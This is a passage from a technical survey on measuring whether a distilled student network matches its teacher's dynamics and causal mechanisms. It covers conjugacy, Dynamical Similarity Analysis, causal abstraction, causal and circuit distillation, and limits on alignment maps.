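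Both notions are difficult to apply when the student is smaller than the teacher. In the two-unit system, the relabelling h(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ satisfies the matching condition with the single-variable student, but it can't be reversed because many states share the same sum. Every continuous relabelling from a plane to a line has this problem. The map from the four-state parity machine to the two-state one is also many-to-one. A small student can be conjugate to a large teacher only on the part of the state space that the teacher's activity occupies. For many networks that part has few dimensions, and researchers often limit the claim further. Durstewitz and colleagues say that many methods are limited to conjugacy within one basin of attraction, the set of starting states that lead to a particular attractor.

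### Comparing long-run behaviour

Testing for conjugacy directly means finding h, which could be almost any function. Most researchers therefore compare features of the two systems' behaviour instead.

One common measure compares how much time each system spends in each region of its state space. The researcher lets both systems run freely for a long time (10,000 steps in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026)), discards the beginning of each run, divides the space into bins and computes

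D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of time the teacher spends in bin i and qᵢ is the student's share. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again, applied to states rather than to answers. If the teacher divides its time equally between two bins and the student divides it 90 to 10, D is 0.51. Bins become impractical with many variables, and *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses mixtures of Gaussian distributions instead.

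The divergence doesn't depend on the order or speed of the visits. A point that circles a ring once a second and a point that circles it once a minute spend the same share of time in each bin, so D is zero.

A comparison of power spectra would tell these two apart. A power spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation occurs at each frequency. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) computes the spectrum of each variable, smooths it, scales it to sum to 1, and measures the Hellinger distance between the teacher's spectrum a and the student's spectrum b:

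H = √(1 − Σ √(a(ω) · b(ω)))

The sum runs over the frequencies ω. H is 0 for identical spectra and 1 for spectra that don't overlap. If half of the teacher's power is at one frequency and half at another, and all of the student's power is at the first, H is 0.54. The spectrum discards timing within the cycle, and averaging H over the variables, as is usual, also discards the relations between them. For example, two units that rise and fall together have the same pair of spectra as two units that take turns.

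Researchers favour long-run measures because tiny differences between states grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Even a perfect student that starts very close to its teacher's state will soon diverge from it, but its long-run statistics should still match. Another quantity to compare is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby states separate. It is positive for a chaotic attractor, zero for a regular oscillation and negative for a stable fixed point. For the pair x/2 and y/8, the exponents are ln(1/2) = −0.69 and ln(1/8) = −2.08, so they do reveal the difference in decay.

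The state divergence provides no information about that pair, because both systems sit at zero after the early part of the run. The same is true of the two-unit system and its single-variable student. These measures discard the early part, where much of what neuroscientists want to explain happens, such as a decision or a reach. A run that starts in one basin also contains no information about the others. Both measures need the two systems in the same coordinates, so researchers typically apply them to observed signals, which makes them a long-run form of output fidelity.

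Even so, these standards are demanding. Durstewitz and colleagues know of no transformer that can reconstruct a dynamical system well enough to meet them. That is a problem for the route Park and colleagues propose, since a transformer without the right dynamics can't pass them on to a student.

Noise makes the scores hard to interpret. In *Data-Based Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Capobianco, Chialva and Rotstein (2026) simulated a noisy system once as the target, then ran the same equations 25 more times from the same starting state, so each rerun was in effect a perfect student. For a simple model of a firing neuron, the divergence, the Hellinger distance and the Wasserstein distance never came close to zero. For the chaotic Lorenz system, a standard test case with three variables, some scores were near zero and others were twice the average.

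Researchers have no agreed threshold for a good score, so Capobianco and colleagues suggest comparing the target with the spread of the student's own runs. They run the student many times, make a histogram of each run, and check whether the target's histogram falls within the usual range in most bins. They also check whether the target's histogram lies above the median about as often as below it. A student can pass both checks and still have the wrong equations, because different systems can produce the same histograms.

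### Comparing fixed points

Fixed points are closer to the rule itself. To find them in a trained network, an analyst starts from many states the network visits and adjusts each state x to reduce ‖f(x) − x‖², the squared distance to its successor f(x). A state where this distance is zero is a fixed point, and a state where it is very small changes so slowly that it may function as one. The analyst then computes the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each point and compares the number, arrangement and stability of the points with the teacher's. If the network receives inputs, the analyst has to hold them constant, since the fixed points can move when the input changes.

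Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, use fixed points to decide how small a student can be. Their networks are linear except for a few ReLU units, each of which is either on or off. Each on-off pattern defines a region of state space where the rule is exactly linear, so a region normally contains at most one fixed point, which can be found by solving a linear equation. A student that reproduces five fixed points therefore needs at least five regions. Since P ReLU units have at most 2ᴾ patterns, the student needs at least three of them.

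Small networks of this kind are hard to train directly. Tamura and Tanaka instead train a larger one and replace its ReLU units with linear ones, except where a replacement would merge two regions with different fixed points. They then retrain the smaller network with guidance from the larger one. This recovered minimal networks even when direct training rarely did. The result supports Park and colleagues' case for distilling small models rather than fitting them directly.

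But fixed points describe a system only locally. Two systems can have the same unstable fixed point with the same eigenvalues, yet activity spiralling outwards from it may settle into a steady oscillation in one and grow without limit in the other.

### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

In *Beyond Geometry*, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) proposed Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), a way to compare whole rules without finding fixed points or a relabelling. DSA fits a linear rule to each system's activity and compares the fitted rules. Earlier methods compared the shapes of the activity, which can differ even when two networks perform the same computation.

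The two-unit system shows how this works. Suppose a researcher records only x₁, once a second. The recording lacks x₂, but earlier values of x₁ carry information about it, so the researcher pairs each reading with the one before: (x₁(t), x₁(t−1)). This is called delay embedding. The next step is to find the linear rule that best predicts the next pair from the present one. Here it is exact:

x₁(t+1) = 0.984 · x₁(t) − 0.135 · x₁(t−1)

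As a matrix A, this rule has rows (0.984, −0.135) and (1, 0), and its eigenvalues are 0.819 and 0.165. These are the factors by which the sum and the difference of the two activities, respectively, shrink in one second. The researcher has therefore recovered both decays by recording one unit, but would have recovered only the slow one by recording the sum alone.

Nonlinear systems need many more delays. Koopman operator theory justifies fitting a linear model to them. It describes a system by how measurements of its state change rather than by how the state itself changes. For any measurement u, the Koopman operator gives its value one step later, u(f(x)). This operator is linear even when f isn't, but it acts on infinitely many measurements. The fitted matrix is a finite approximation that uses the delayed readings as the measurements. In practice, DSA also compresses the readings to r dimensions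 before fitting.

The last step compares the teacher's matrix A with the student's matrix B:

d(A, B) = min over C of ‖A − C B C⁻¹‖

Here C ranges over the orthogonal matrices, which rotate and reflect without stretching, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distance is zero if some rotation or reflection turns one rule into the other.

Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, tested DSA against two measures of shape, Procrustes analysis and centered kernel alignment. They added different noise to two copies of the same piece of a Lorenz trajectory, then reduced the noise in steps. A good measure of dynamics should hardly change as the noise falls. DSA changed by 0.017, compared with 0.039 and 0.045 for the other two. The advantage is small, and DSA also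 stayed furthest from zero even though the underlying trajectories were identical.

A test on trained networks separated the measures more clearly. Guilhot and colleagues trained RNNs on a compound task after pretraining them on some, all or none of its parts. Earlier work predicted that networks pretrained on more of the parts would have dynamics more like those of a network trained freely on the whole task. Of the three measures, only DSA put the groups in the expected order. This supports using DSA to rank networks by similarity, but not reading a particular distance as "same" or "different".

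DSA also ignores inputs, so two networks with the same internal rule may look different if they receive different signals. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) extends DSA by estimating the effects of the input separately from the internal rule and comparing the networks on both.

The original method is also slow, which matters when comparing hundreds of students. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) speeds it up in two ways. First, its method, fastDSA, chooses r automatically, using a threshold from random matrix theory that separates signal from noise. For a Lorenz system spread over 128 channels with moderate noise, the threshold correctly gave three dimensions. Second, fastDSA replaces the original search for C, which restores exact orthogonality after every step. That restoration can take most of the running time, and fastDSA offers three alternatives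 that handle the orthogonality requirement with less computation.

To test fastDSA, Behrad and colleagues simulated a ring attractor, a closed loop of states where a network can store an angle. The fastDSA distance stayed small when they deformed the ring and rose when they turned it into a line. But fastDSA has the same objective as DSA, so an objection to DSA's orthogonal alignment also applies to fastDSA.

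### The case against orthogonal alignment

Godara and colleagues raised that objection in July 2026. They argue that orthogonal alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy.

The pair x/2 and y/8 shows that two systems can be conjugate without having a DSA distance of zero. If the teacher's measurements are x, x² and x³, each step multiplies them by 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the teacher's matrix is diagonal with those entries. If the student's measurements are y, y² and y³, its matrix is diagonal with entries 1/8, 1/64 and 1/512. Rotations and reflections can't change eigenvalues, so the smallest distance that DSA can find is 0.46.

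A researcher who cares about time constants might welcome that result, since these systems do decay at different rates. But the objection also applies to smooth relabellings, which leave the time constants alone yet can stretch some regions of state space and squeeze others. The matrix that connects the two sets of measurements is then generally not orthogonal, so DSA doesn't consider it.

Orthogonal alignment isn't sufficient because it permits matches that no relabelling of states could produce. For example, an orthogonal matrix can exchange a constant measurement for one that varies from state to state, but a constant measurement stays constant however the states are relabelled. Godara and colleagues' counterexample, in essence, compares two systems that shift endless sequences of symbols by one place, one using two symbols and the other three. Their Koopman operators match perfectly under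 the infinite-dimensional version of an orthogonal alignment. But conjugate systems have the same number of fixed points, which here are the sequences that a shift leaves unchanged. The first system has 2 and the second has 3, so they aren't conjugate.

The proposed replacement, Conjugacy-based Similarity Analysis (CSA), starts from relabellings. The researcher supplies a family of candidates h_θ, with one or more adjustable numbers θ. For each candidate, CSA finds the matrix P_θ that best predicts the student's measurements of the relabelled state from the teacher's measurements of the original one. With F for the teacher's matrix and G for the student's, the score is

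d(F, G) = min over θ of ‖P_θ F − G P_θ‖ / ‖P_θ‖

In the cube example, let the student's only measurement be y. Since y = x³, P selects the third of the teacher's measurements, so P = (0, 0, 1). Then PF = (0, 0, 1/8), and GP = 1/8 · (0, 0, 1), which equals PF. The score is therefore zero, as it should be for conjugate systems, and θ identifies the relabelling that connects them.

Godara and colleagues tested both methods on the logistic map, f(x) = kx(1 − x), where x lies between 0 and 1. They used ten values of k from 2, where the state settles at a fixed point, to 4, where it is chaotic. They computed the distance between every pair of systems, then relabelled the states of one system in each pair with h_θ(x) = x + θ sin(πx) and computed the distances again. This function is smooth and has a smooth inverse for the values of θ they used, so a measure of conjugacy should give the same pattern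 of distances both times.

With CSA, the correlation between the old and new distances stayed close to 1 as θ rose from 0 to 0.3, and the method recovered the value of θ they had used. With DSA, the correlation fell below 0.5. In another test, they left the states unchanged and described the same systems with two different sets of 25 measurements, one made up of sines and cosines and the other of polynomials. The correlation was 0.98 for CSA and 0.67 for DSA.

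They also tested the delay embedding that DSA normally uses, on a state that moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1/2 at each step. As they made the relabelling more uneven, the DSA distance, scaled for the number of dimensions, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8. The CSA distance never exceeded about 0.08.

These results are good evidence against reading a DSA distance as a test of conjugacy. They are weaker evidence that CSA is a practical tool, because every system tested had a single variable and Godara and colleagues always gave CSA a family of relabellings that contained the true one. Nobody knows the right family for real networks, so a high score could mean either that the student has the wrong dynamics or that the family lacks the right relabelling. Godara and colleagues say they meant to isolate a mathematical problem rather than offer a finished method, and they suggest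 invertible neural networks as a possible, more flexible family.

*Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) takes roughly that approach. Its method, DFORM, learns a nonlinear change of coordinates that aligns the trajectories of two models as close to one-to-one as possible. A learned change of coordinates is still only approximate. *An Improved Autoencoder Conjugacy Network to Learn Chaotic Maps* (2025) calls such a map a "defective conjugacy", under which the two systems may not share all their orbits.

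### Simulated teachers with known dynamics

To test whether a measure detects bad dynamics, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. The Toolkit that Versteeg and colleagues published in October 2026 provides such cases. They train a network on a task, use its internal activity to simulate the spikes of a population of neurons, and then train other models to reproduce that activity. The task-trained network serves as the teacher, and researchers can inspect its dynamics. These other models learn from noisy spikes, whereas a student in ordinary distillation learns from the teacher's outputs.

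The Toolkit has five tasks. The simplest is a three-bit version of the memory described above, where the teacher's stable fixed points form the eight corners of a cube. Another combines 15 short cognitive tasks, and a third has the network move a simulated arm with six muscles. In the fourth, the network stores a stimulus in the timing of an oscillation. In the last, it compares two cues while its activity is nearly chaotic.

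Three of the metrics together show how a student can reproduce activity well while its internal state is wrong. Each is an R², the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, where 1 is perfect. Rate R² measures how well the student predicts the firing rates of the simulated neurons. State R² measures how well a linear function of the teacher's internal state predicts the student's, and it falls when the student has activity with no counterpart in the teacher. Cycle consistency measures how well the student's internal state can be recovered from its own predicted rates. If part of the state has no effect on the rates, it may have no counterpart in the teacher. Cycle consistency doesn't require access to the teacher, so it also works on recordings from real brains.

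Versteeg and colleagues fitted 35 models of seven sizes, from 2 to 64 internal variables, to the three-bit memory. The smallest reproduced the firing rates poorly. Beyond a certain size, the fit to the rates stopped improving, and State R² and cycle consistency declined because the larger models had features that the teacher lacks. The models whose largest Lyapunov exponent best matched the teacher's had 8 to 16 variables. The other metrics don't use the exponent, so this result independently supports choosing a medium-sized model.

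The problem was clearer in the oscillation task, where Rate R² rose from 0.68 to 0.77 as the models grew, while State R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The teacher distinguished the two stimuli by the timing of its activity within each cycle, but the student's internal states suggested a distinction by level of activity. A researcher who chose the model with the highest Rate R² would have chosen the one whose internal states were most misleading.

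The worst failures occurred when the models also had to infer the teacher's inputs. Versteeg and colleagues fitted models with two components, one that infers the input and one that supplies the dynamics. Some of these models had internal activity almost identical to the teacher's but none of its fixed points. The input component had driven the changes in state, so the dynamics component did not have to learn to hold a memory. Only the models that inferred the inputs accurately had the right fixed points.

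This problem is less serious when the teacher is an artificial network, because a researcher can record its inputs. But known inputs can also mislead. On the arm task, where the models received the true inputs, even a purely linear model appeared to capture the teacher's activity. Much of the structure in that activity could have come straight from the inputs, which included muscle lengths and speeds.

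None of the three metrics compares the rules directly, and all three can miss something the student leaves out. Suppose the single-variable student has to reproduce only the sum x₁ + x₂ and does so perfectly. Its state is a linear function of the teacher's, and its whole state can be recovered from its output, so it scores 1 on all three metrics even though it lacks the fast decay. The Toolkit largely avoids this problem because it simulates neurons from many of the teacher's units, so a missing feature usually lowers Rate R². A researcher who distils from outputs alone does not have this protection. Versteeg and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the rules themselves would be better, and suggest using teachers for which this is feasible, such as low-rank RNNs.

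### Training a student to share the dynamics

Instead of testing for shared dynamics afterwards, a researcher can train for them. Cotler, Tai and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Populations of Neural Networks via Dynamical Model Embedding*, do this with a method called DYNAMO, in which one student learns to imitate a whole collection of teachers. The student is an RNN with an extra input θ, a short list of numbers that sets which teacher it imitates. For a teacher with hidden states x₁, x₂, …, x_T over T time steps, and a student with hidden states s₁, s₂, …, s_T, training minimises

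L = (1/T) Σₜ ‖V(sₜ) − xₜ‖² + λ · (1/T) Σₜ (difference in outputs at time t)

V is a map from the student's states to the teacher's, learned jointly with the other parameters, and λ sets the weight on outputs. V is the same at every time step, so it can't compensate for a mismatch in the dynamics by changing over the sequence. It maps from student to teacher because, if training instead compared the student's state sₜ with a learned function of the teacher's state xₜ, both could shrink to zero and the loss would vanish without the student having learned anything.

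Write f(x, u) for the teacher's next state after input u, and g(s, u) for the student's. The first term of the loss is zero if the two start from matching states and

V(g(s, u)) = f(V(s), u)

This is the condition for conjugacy with V as the relabelling, except that V doesn't have to be reversible. A student that satisfies it could still have extra activity that V discards, but it couldn't leave out anything the teacher does on the training inputs. The single-variable student would fail, since no function of the sum can recover x₁ and x₂ separately. State R² checks the opposite direction, from teacher to student, and detects the extra activity. Using both would come much closer to testing for a reversible relabelling than using either alone.

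Cotler and colleagues applied DYNAMO to 20 networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Ten had learned from half as many reviews as the others. Earlier studies had found that such networks keep a running total of sentiment along a line attractor, which is a line of states that hardly change. The line x₁ = x₂ in the two-unit system is an example when the coupling is 1. The values of θ fell into two groups according to the amount of training data. The line attractors had very similar shapes within each group and changed gradually from short and fat to tall and thin between the groups.

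Cotler and colleagues suggest that the networks within a group are topologically conjugate to one another, but they call this interpretation speculative. It requires V to be reversible, which they assumed but did not test. They also looked for the line attractors in the student, not in the 20 teachers. A student whose dynamics vary smoothly with θ will have similar attractors for similar values of θ, so the resemblance comes partly from the method.

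The student was also not a structured model. It had 512 hidden units, twice as many as each teacher, and they had to analyse it by searching for fixed points. The loss would work equally well for a student with two variables, and might be more informative. If V(sₜ) stayed far from xₜ however long training lasted, that would suggest either that the teacher's activity needs more than two dimensions or that training had failed to find a good solution.

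Chaotic teachers need additional help, because the error signals grow exponentially as they pass back through time. One remedy that Durstewitz and colleagues describe is generalised teacher forcing, which pulls the student's state part of the way towards the state inferred from the data at every step:

s̃ₜ = (1 − α) · sₜ + α · (state inferred from the data)

When α is 1, the student's errors never carry over to later steps, but when α is 0 they can grow out of control. A value in between lets the student run on its own for long enough to learn the long-run behaviour. Other methods add the Lyapunov exponent or the long-run distribution of states to the loss. A student trained that way should do well on those measures, so a fair test would have to use different ones.

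Even a smooth, reversible relabelling doesn't determine which parts of the student correspond to which parts of the teacher. For example, a student of the two-unit system could use the variables S = x₁ + x₂ and D = x₁ − x₂, which follow dS/dt = −0.2S and dD/dt = −1.8D. This student has both of the teacher's decay rates and is smoothly conjugate to it. But S and D don't influence each other, whereas the teacher's units excite each other. Holding D at zero therefore doesn't change the decay of S, while holding x₁ at zero in the teacher makes x₂ decay faster.

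## The view that the student must respond alike to internal interventions

Neuroscientists often switch off groups of neurons to find out what they do. The student with variables S and D offers no obvious way to predict the effect of switching off one of its teacher's units. On the causal view, a student that wrongly predicts such effects doesn't explain its teacher, however well it matches the teacher's outputs or dynamics.

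Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start from a philosophical account of explanation that supports this view. On this account, explaining something means identifying what makes a difference to it, answering questions about what would happen if things were different, and making it possible, at least in principle, to control it. Changing a model's inputs answers some of these questions. But an explanation of how the model computes its answer also has to cover what would happen if the computation itself changed, so researchers need to intervene inside both models and compare the results.

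### Swapping a value between two runs

Two models can add a, b and c in different ways. One computes p = a + b and then p + c, while the other computes q = b + c and then a + q. Their outputs agree on every input, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them.

An interchange intervention can. It uses two inputs, called the base and the source. The researcher runs a model on the source and records an internal value, then runs the model on the base with the recorded value in place of its own. Here the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 9):

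| Model | Base output | Source output | Value from the source | Base output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b first | 6 | 18 | p = 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| b + c first | 6 | 18 | q = 14 | 1 + 14 = 15 |

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange-intervention accuracy as the proportion of matched swaps after which the two models give the same output. If we match p with q, the two adders agree after a swap only when a and c change by the same amount between base and source. With random digits from 0 to 9, that happens 6.7% of the time, although the adders always agree when nothing is swapped.

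*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used such swaps to compare trained networks with a much simpler model. The networks classified how one sentence's meaning relates to another's. The simple model found the relation between matching phrases, such as the two sentences' objects, and used it to compute the relation between the whole sentences. The researchers searched each network for a place where swapping the activity had the same effect on the output as swapping the phrase relation in the simple model.

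### Matching parts of one model to parts of the other

Each adder has only one intermediate value, so it is obvious what to swap. For larger models, a researcher has to decide which parts correspond. Causal abstraction is the formal definition of a successful match. Let i be an intervention on the teacher, let ω(i) be the corresponding intervention on the student, and let τ translate the teacher's internal values into the student's. The student is a causal abstraction of the teacher if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

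τ(teacher's values under i) = student's values under ω(i)

The condition resembles the one for conjugacy, with an intervention in place of a time step. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this condition doesn't determine where in the teacher each student variable is located. A constructive abstraction does, because it assigns each student variable a separate group of teacher variables and leaves any remaining teacher variables unassigned.

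Geiger and colleagues give an example of such a group. A small network receives two pairs of numbers and computes whether the numbers are equal in both pairs or different in both. Two of its hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the first pair. These values are equal only when x₁ = x₂, so together the units correspond to one true-or-false variable in a simpler model, "the first two numbers are equal".

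Trained networks are rarely this tidy. They tend to spread several variables over the same units, so no group of units corresponds to one variable. Researchers therefore usually transform the activity before they swap anything, using a reversible function called an alignment map. In distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), the map is an orthogonal matrix R, which for most purposes is a rotation. The method rotates the base and source states, replaces some coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotates the result back:

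h_new = R⁻¹(K·R·h_base + (I − K)·R·h_source)

K is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each coordinate to keep and a 0 for each to replace, and I is the identity matrix. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only R, so that the network's output after the swap matches the simpler model's output after its own swap. In a trained network that solved the task with two pairs, no grouping of the units gave a match, but a rotation did.

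Whether the student with variables S and D passes also depends on the choice of map. It fails if each of its variables has to match one of the teacher's units, but passes if the map can be a rotation, because S and D are the teacher's coordinates turned by 45 degrees and rescaled. Under that map, holding x₁ at zero in the teacher corresponds to changing S and D together so that S + D stays at zero, and the student correctly gives a time constant of 1 second.

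Causal abstraction also lets a student omit details of the teacher. The single-variable student s passes once a rotation has separated the sum x₁ + x₂ from the difference. Setting the sum to 3 in the teacher then produces the same outputs as setting s to 3 in the student. The student has no variable for x₁ alone, but the definition tests it only on interventions that it can represent.

Most of this research compares a network with a human-written algorithm. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) compares two networks directly, which is closer to what distillation needs. The method learns a rotation for each network, transfers values from one to the other, and checks whether the receiving network then behaves as expected.

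### Causal distillation for language models

Many distillation methods already train the student's hidden states to resemble the teacher's. But a hidden state can contain information that the model doesn't use properly. In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a linear function of the hidden state in nine time-series forecasting models could recover properties of the series, such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of an oscillation. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and property, the recovery scored above 0.95, where 1 matches an observer who knows the form of the underlying law. They then changed one property in the input and measured the change in the forecast. The median response was 0.46 of the reference response, and three models responded to a change in slope in the wrong direction. A student could therefore have the same readable information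 as its teacher and use it differently.

In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021) trained students to match the effects of interventions as well. The teacher was a 12-layer BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. The students had three or six layers and started with weights copied from some of the teacher's layers.

The method uses a fixed alignment between teacher and student layers. In its fullest version, each layer of the three-layer student corresponds to a block of four teacher layers, and each layer of the six-layer student to a block of two. Each training step draws a base sentence and a source sentence, picks one of the aligned student layers at random, and selects 30% of the word positions. Both models process the source, and their activity at the chosen layer and positions is recorded. Each model then processes the base, with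 its activity there replaced by the activity recorded from the source.

In one illustration, the base is "I ate some ___" and the source is "The water ___ solid". After the swap, the teacher predicts "pizza" and the student predicts "salad", so training pushes the student towards "pizza". Each model receives its own recorded activity and never the other's. The two can therefore encode information differently, provided that swapping it has the same effect. The added loss is

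L_swap = Σ CE(student's output after its swap, teacher's output after its swap)

where the sum runs over pairs of sentences. CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training adds this term, with equal weight, to three ordinary ones: predicting the missing word, matching the teacher's normal outputs, and matching the hidden states of its last layer.

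The table compares ordinary distillation with the version that adds swaps under the full alignment. All students learned from the same text, and the scores are averages over 15 runs. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the missing word, so lower is better. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tests.

| Student | Perplexity | GLUE | Question answering (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, ordinary | 15.69 | 75.80 | 79.99 |
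| Six layers, with swaps | 13.59 | 76.67 | 81.33 |
| Three layers, ordinary | 29.51 | 67.42 | 68.38 |
| Three layers, with swaps | 24.85 | 69.36 | 70.50 |

The improvement is consistent, but these are all task scores, and Mason-Williams and colleagues showed with their uniform control that a student can improve on a task without copying its teacher. Wu and colleagues' main results don't include interchange-intervention accuracy on sentences held back from training, which they would have needed to report to show that the students had become better causal models of BERT.

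Another of their alignments paired the student's first two layers with two layers near the end of the teacher. With it, the six-layer student scored 76.80 on GLUE, slightly above the 76.67 it scored with the full alignment. This gives some reason to doubt that the gain on GLUE came from copying the teacher's causal structure, because two such different alignments would probably not have done equally well if it had. The full alignment did give lower perplexity, at 13.59 against 14.93.

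Later work sometimes describes the method in stronger terms. *CAuSE* (2025), which uses interchange training to explain classifiers' decisions, contrasts it with ordinary teacher-student training and presents it as ensuring that the student mirrors the teacher's internal decision process. The loss only pushes the student toward such a match, so researchers still have to measure how close the match is and whether it extends to new inputs.

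### Circuit Distillation

In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) try to transfer one specific mechanism rather than the whole pattern of effects. A circuit is a small set of components that together perform a task. The components they work with are attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between word positions.

The experiments used two tasks. In entity tracking, the prompt lists which object is in each of several boxes, and the model has to name what one of them contains. In the theory-of-mind task, two characters in a story each fill a container, sometimes without seeing what the other does, and the model has to identify what one of them believes. The students were versions of Llama 3 with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The teachers were 8-billion-parameter versions with extra training, which scored 0.85 on entity tracking and 0.76 on theory of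 mind.

For entity tracking, Wadhwa and colleagues found the circuits by path patching. They ran a model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one with the boxes and objects randomised. They then copied one head's activity from the corrupted run into the normal run and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They added the heads with the largest effect at the last position to the circuit and worked backwards to the heads that supplied them with information. Finally, they paired each head in the student's circuit with a teacher head whose ablation had a similar effect on the task.

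Training combines the usual cross-entropy loss on the teacher's answers with a term that rewards similarity between paired heads. The measure of similarity is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when two heads treat the same prompts as alike. If X and Y hold the two heads' activity, with one row for each prompt and the averages subtracted, the common linear form is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

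The similarity score is 1 when the two sets of activity are the same up to rotation and scale. Training changes only the heads in the circuit, which are 11–15% of the student's attention heads. Circuit Distillation uses interventions to choose and pair the heads, then trains the student by aligning the heads' activity rather than their effects. Unlike the method of Wu and colleagues, it makes no interventions during training.

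These are the accuracies for the 3-billion-parameter student:

| Training | Entity tracking | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary distillation, all weights | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Answers, plus alignment of whole layers | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Answers, plus alignment of randomly paired heads | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Circuit Distillation | 0.82 | 0.65 |

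The smaller student's score rose from 0.68 to 0.77 on entity tracking and from 0.55 to 0.64 on theory of mind. The advantage over aligning whole layers was statistically significant in every case except that of the larger student on theory of mind.

Training with randomly paired heads did worse than no training at all, so the choice of pairing matters. But this doesn't establish that the student acquired a mechanism from the teacher. Forcing a head to resemble an unrelated one could damage a circuit that already worked, and a good pairing might help only by avoiding that damage.

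In October 2026, Wadhwa and colleagues added direct tests on new prompts, using the smaller student on entity tracking:

| Measure | Before training | Teacher's answers only | Circuit Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention from key heads to the correct object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of paired heads' causal importance | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

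The rise in CKA is unsurprising because training rewarded it, though CKA with teacher heads outside the pairs stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. The other two measures, attention and causal importance, are more informative. In the teacher, some heads attend from the last word of the prompt to the object in the right box, and the matching student heads came to do this more strongly. A head's causal importance is the drop in the probability of the right answer when path patching corrupts that head. After Circuit Distillation, the student's most important heads were more often the counterparts of the teacher's most important heads.

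Wadhwa and colleagues also report that 18 of the student's 20 most important heads at the last position belonged to the trained circuit, compared with 16 after training on answers alone. This figure is weak evidence of transfer because all 20 belonged to the circuit before training.

The results support some transfer of mechanism for this student on this task. For the other three combinations of student and task, they show only better performance. Even in the best case, the rank correlation of 0.55 leaves plenty of disagreement, and it compares how much the heads matter rather than which answer each model gives after the same swap. The student also had a working circuit before training, which scored 0.65 on its own when the whole model scored 0.68. Distillation therefore seems to have made an existing mechanism more like the teacher's, which is easier than creating a new one. A structured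 student such as an automaton would have no attention heads to pair with the teacher's.

### Maps that can match anything

A student with a different form from its teacher needs an alignment map, and the main objection to the causal view is that a flexible enough map makes the test meaningless. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under five conditions, some map makes any given algorithm a causal abstraction of any given network. The conditions are:

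- The possible inputs can be listed, as text strings can.
- Every layer retains enough information to identify the input.
- For every possible output, every layer has some state that produces it.
- The network is large enough, and ordered in a suitable way, to fit the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right outputs for the task, as the algorithm does.

In distillation, the "algorithm" is the student. If the map can be any reversible function, any student of this kind that matches its teacher's outputs also passes the causal test, so causal fidelity adds nothing to output fidelity.

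The adders show roughly how this happens. Suppose a teacher keeps a, b and c in its hidden layer and adds a and b first, but a researcher wants to show that it computes q = b + c. The map can turn each hidden state into two parts, the value of q and a label that identifies the input. The base (1, 2, 3) becomes q = 5 with the label "1, 2, 3". After the swap, it becomes q = 14 with the same label. No input produces that combination, so the map can send it back to any unused hidden state. If the teacher outputs 15 from that state, the answer is right, but the map has computed it rather than the teacher.

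Such maps can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as maps and tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With an eight-layer map, they reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights, although these models don't meet the theorem's fifth condition. On the task with two pairs, they scored over 80% on a much smaller network with random weights.

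The maps didn't always succeed. One algorithm for the task with two pairs copied the first item and then computed the answer in one step. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% with every map, apparently because the maps were too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it.

This objection applies less directly to the method of Wu and colleagues, because they fixed the alignment in advance and trained the student to fit it. But with a fixed alignment, a poor score could mean either that the student works differently or that the researchers paired the wrong layers.

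### Restricting the map

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. On their minimal definition, if any map is allowed, every network implements every algorithm, and the map gives a researcher control over the network. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network. People want explanations that also predict what a network will do on new inputs or after further training, and they expect a map to help with that only if it follows how the network encodes information.

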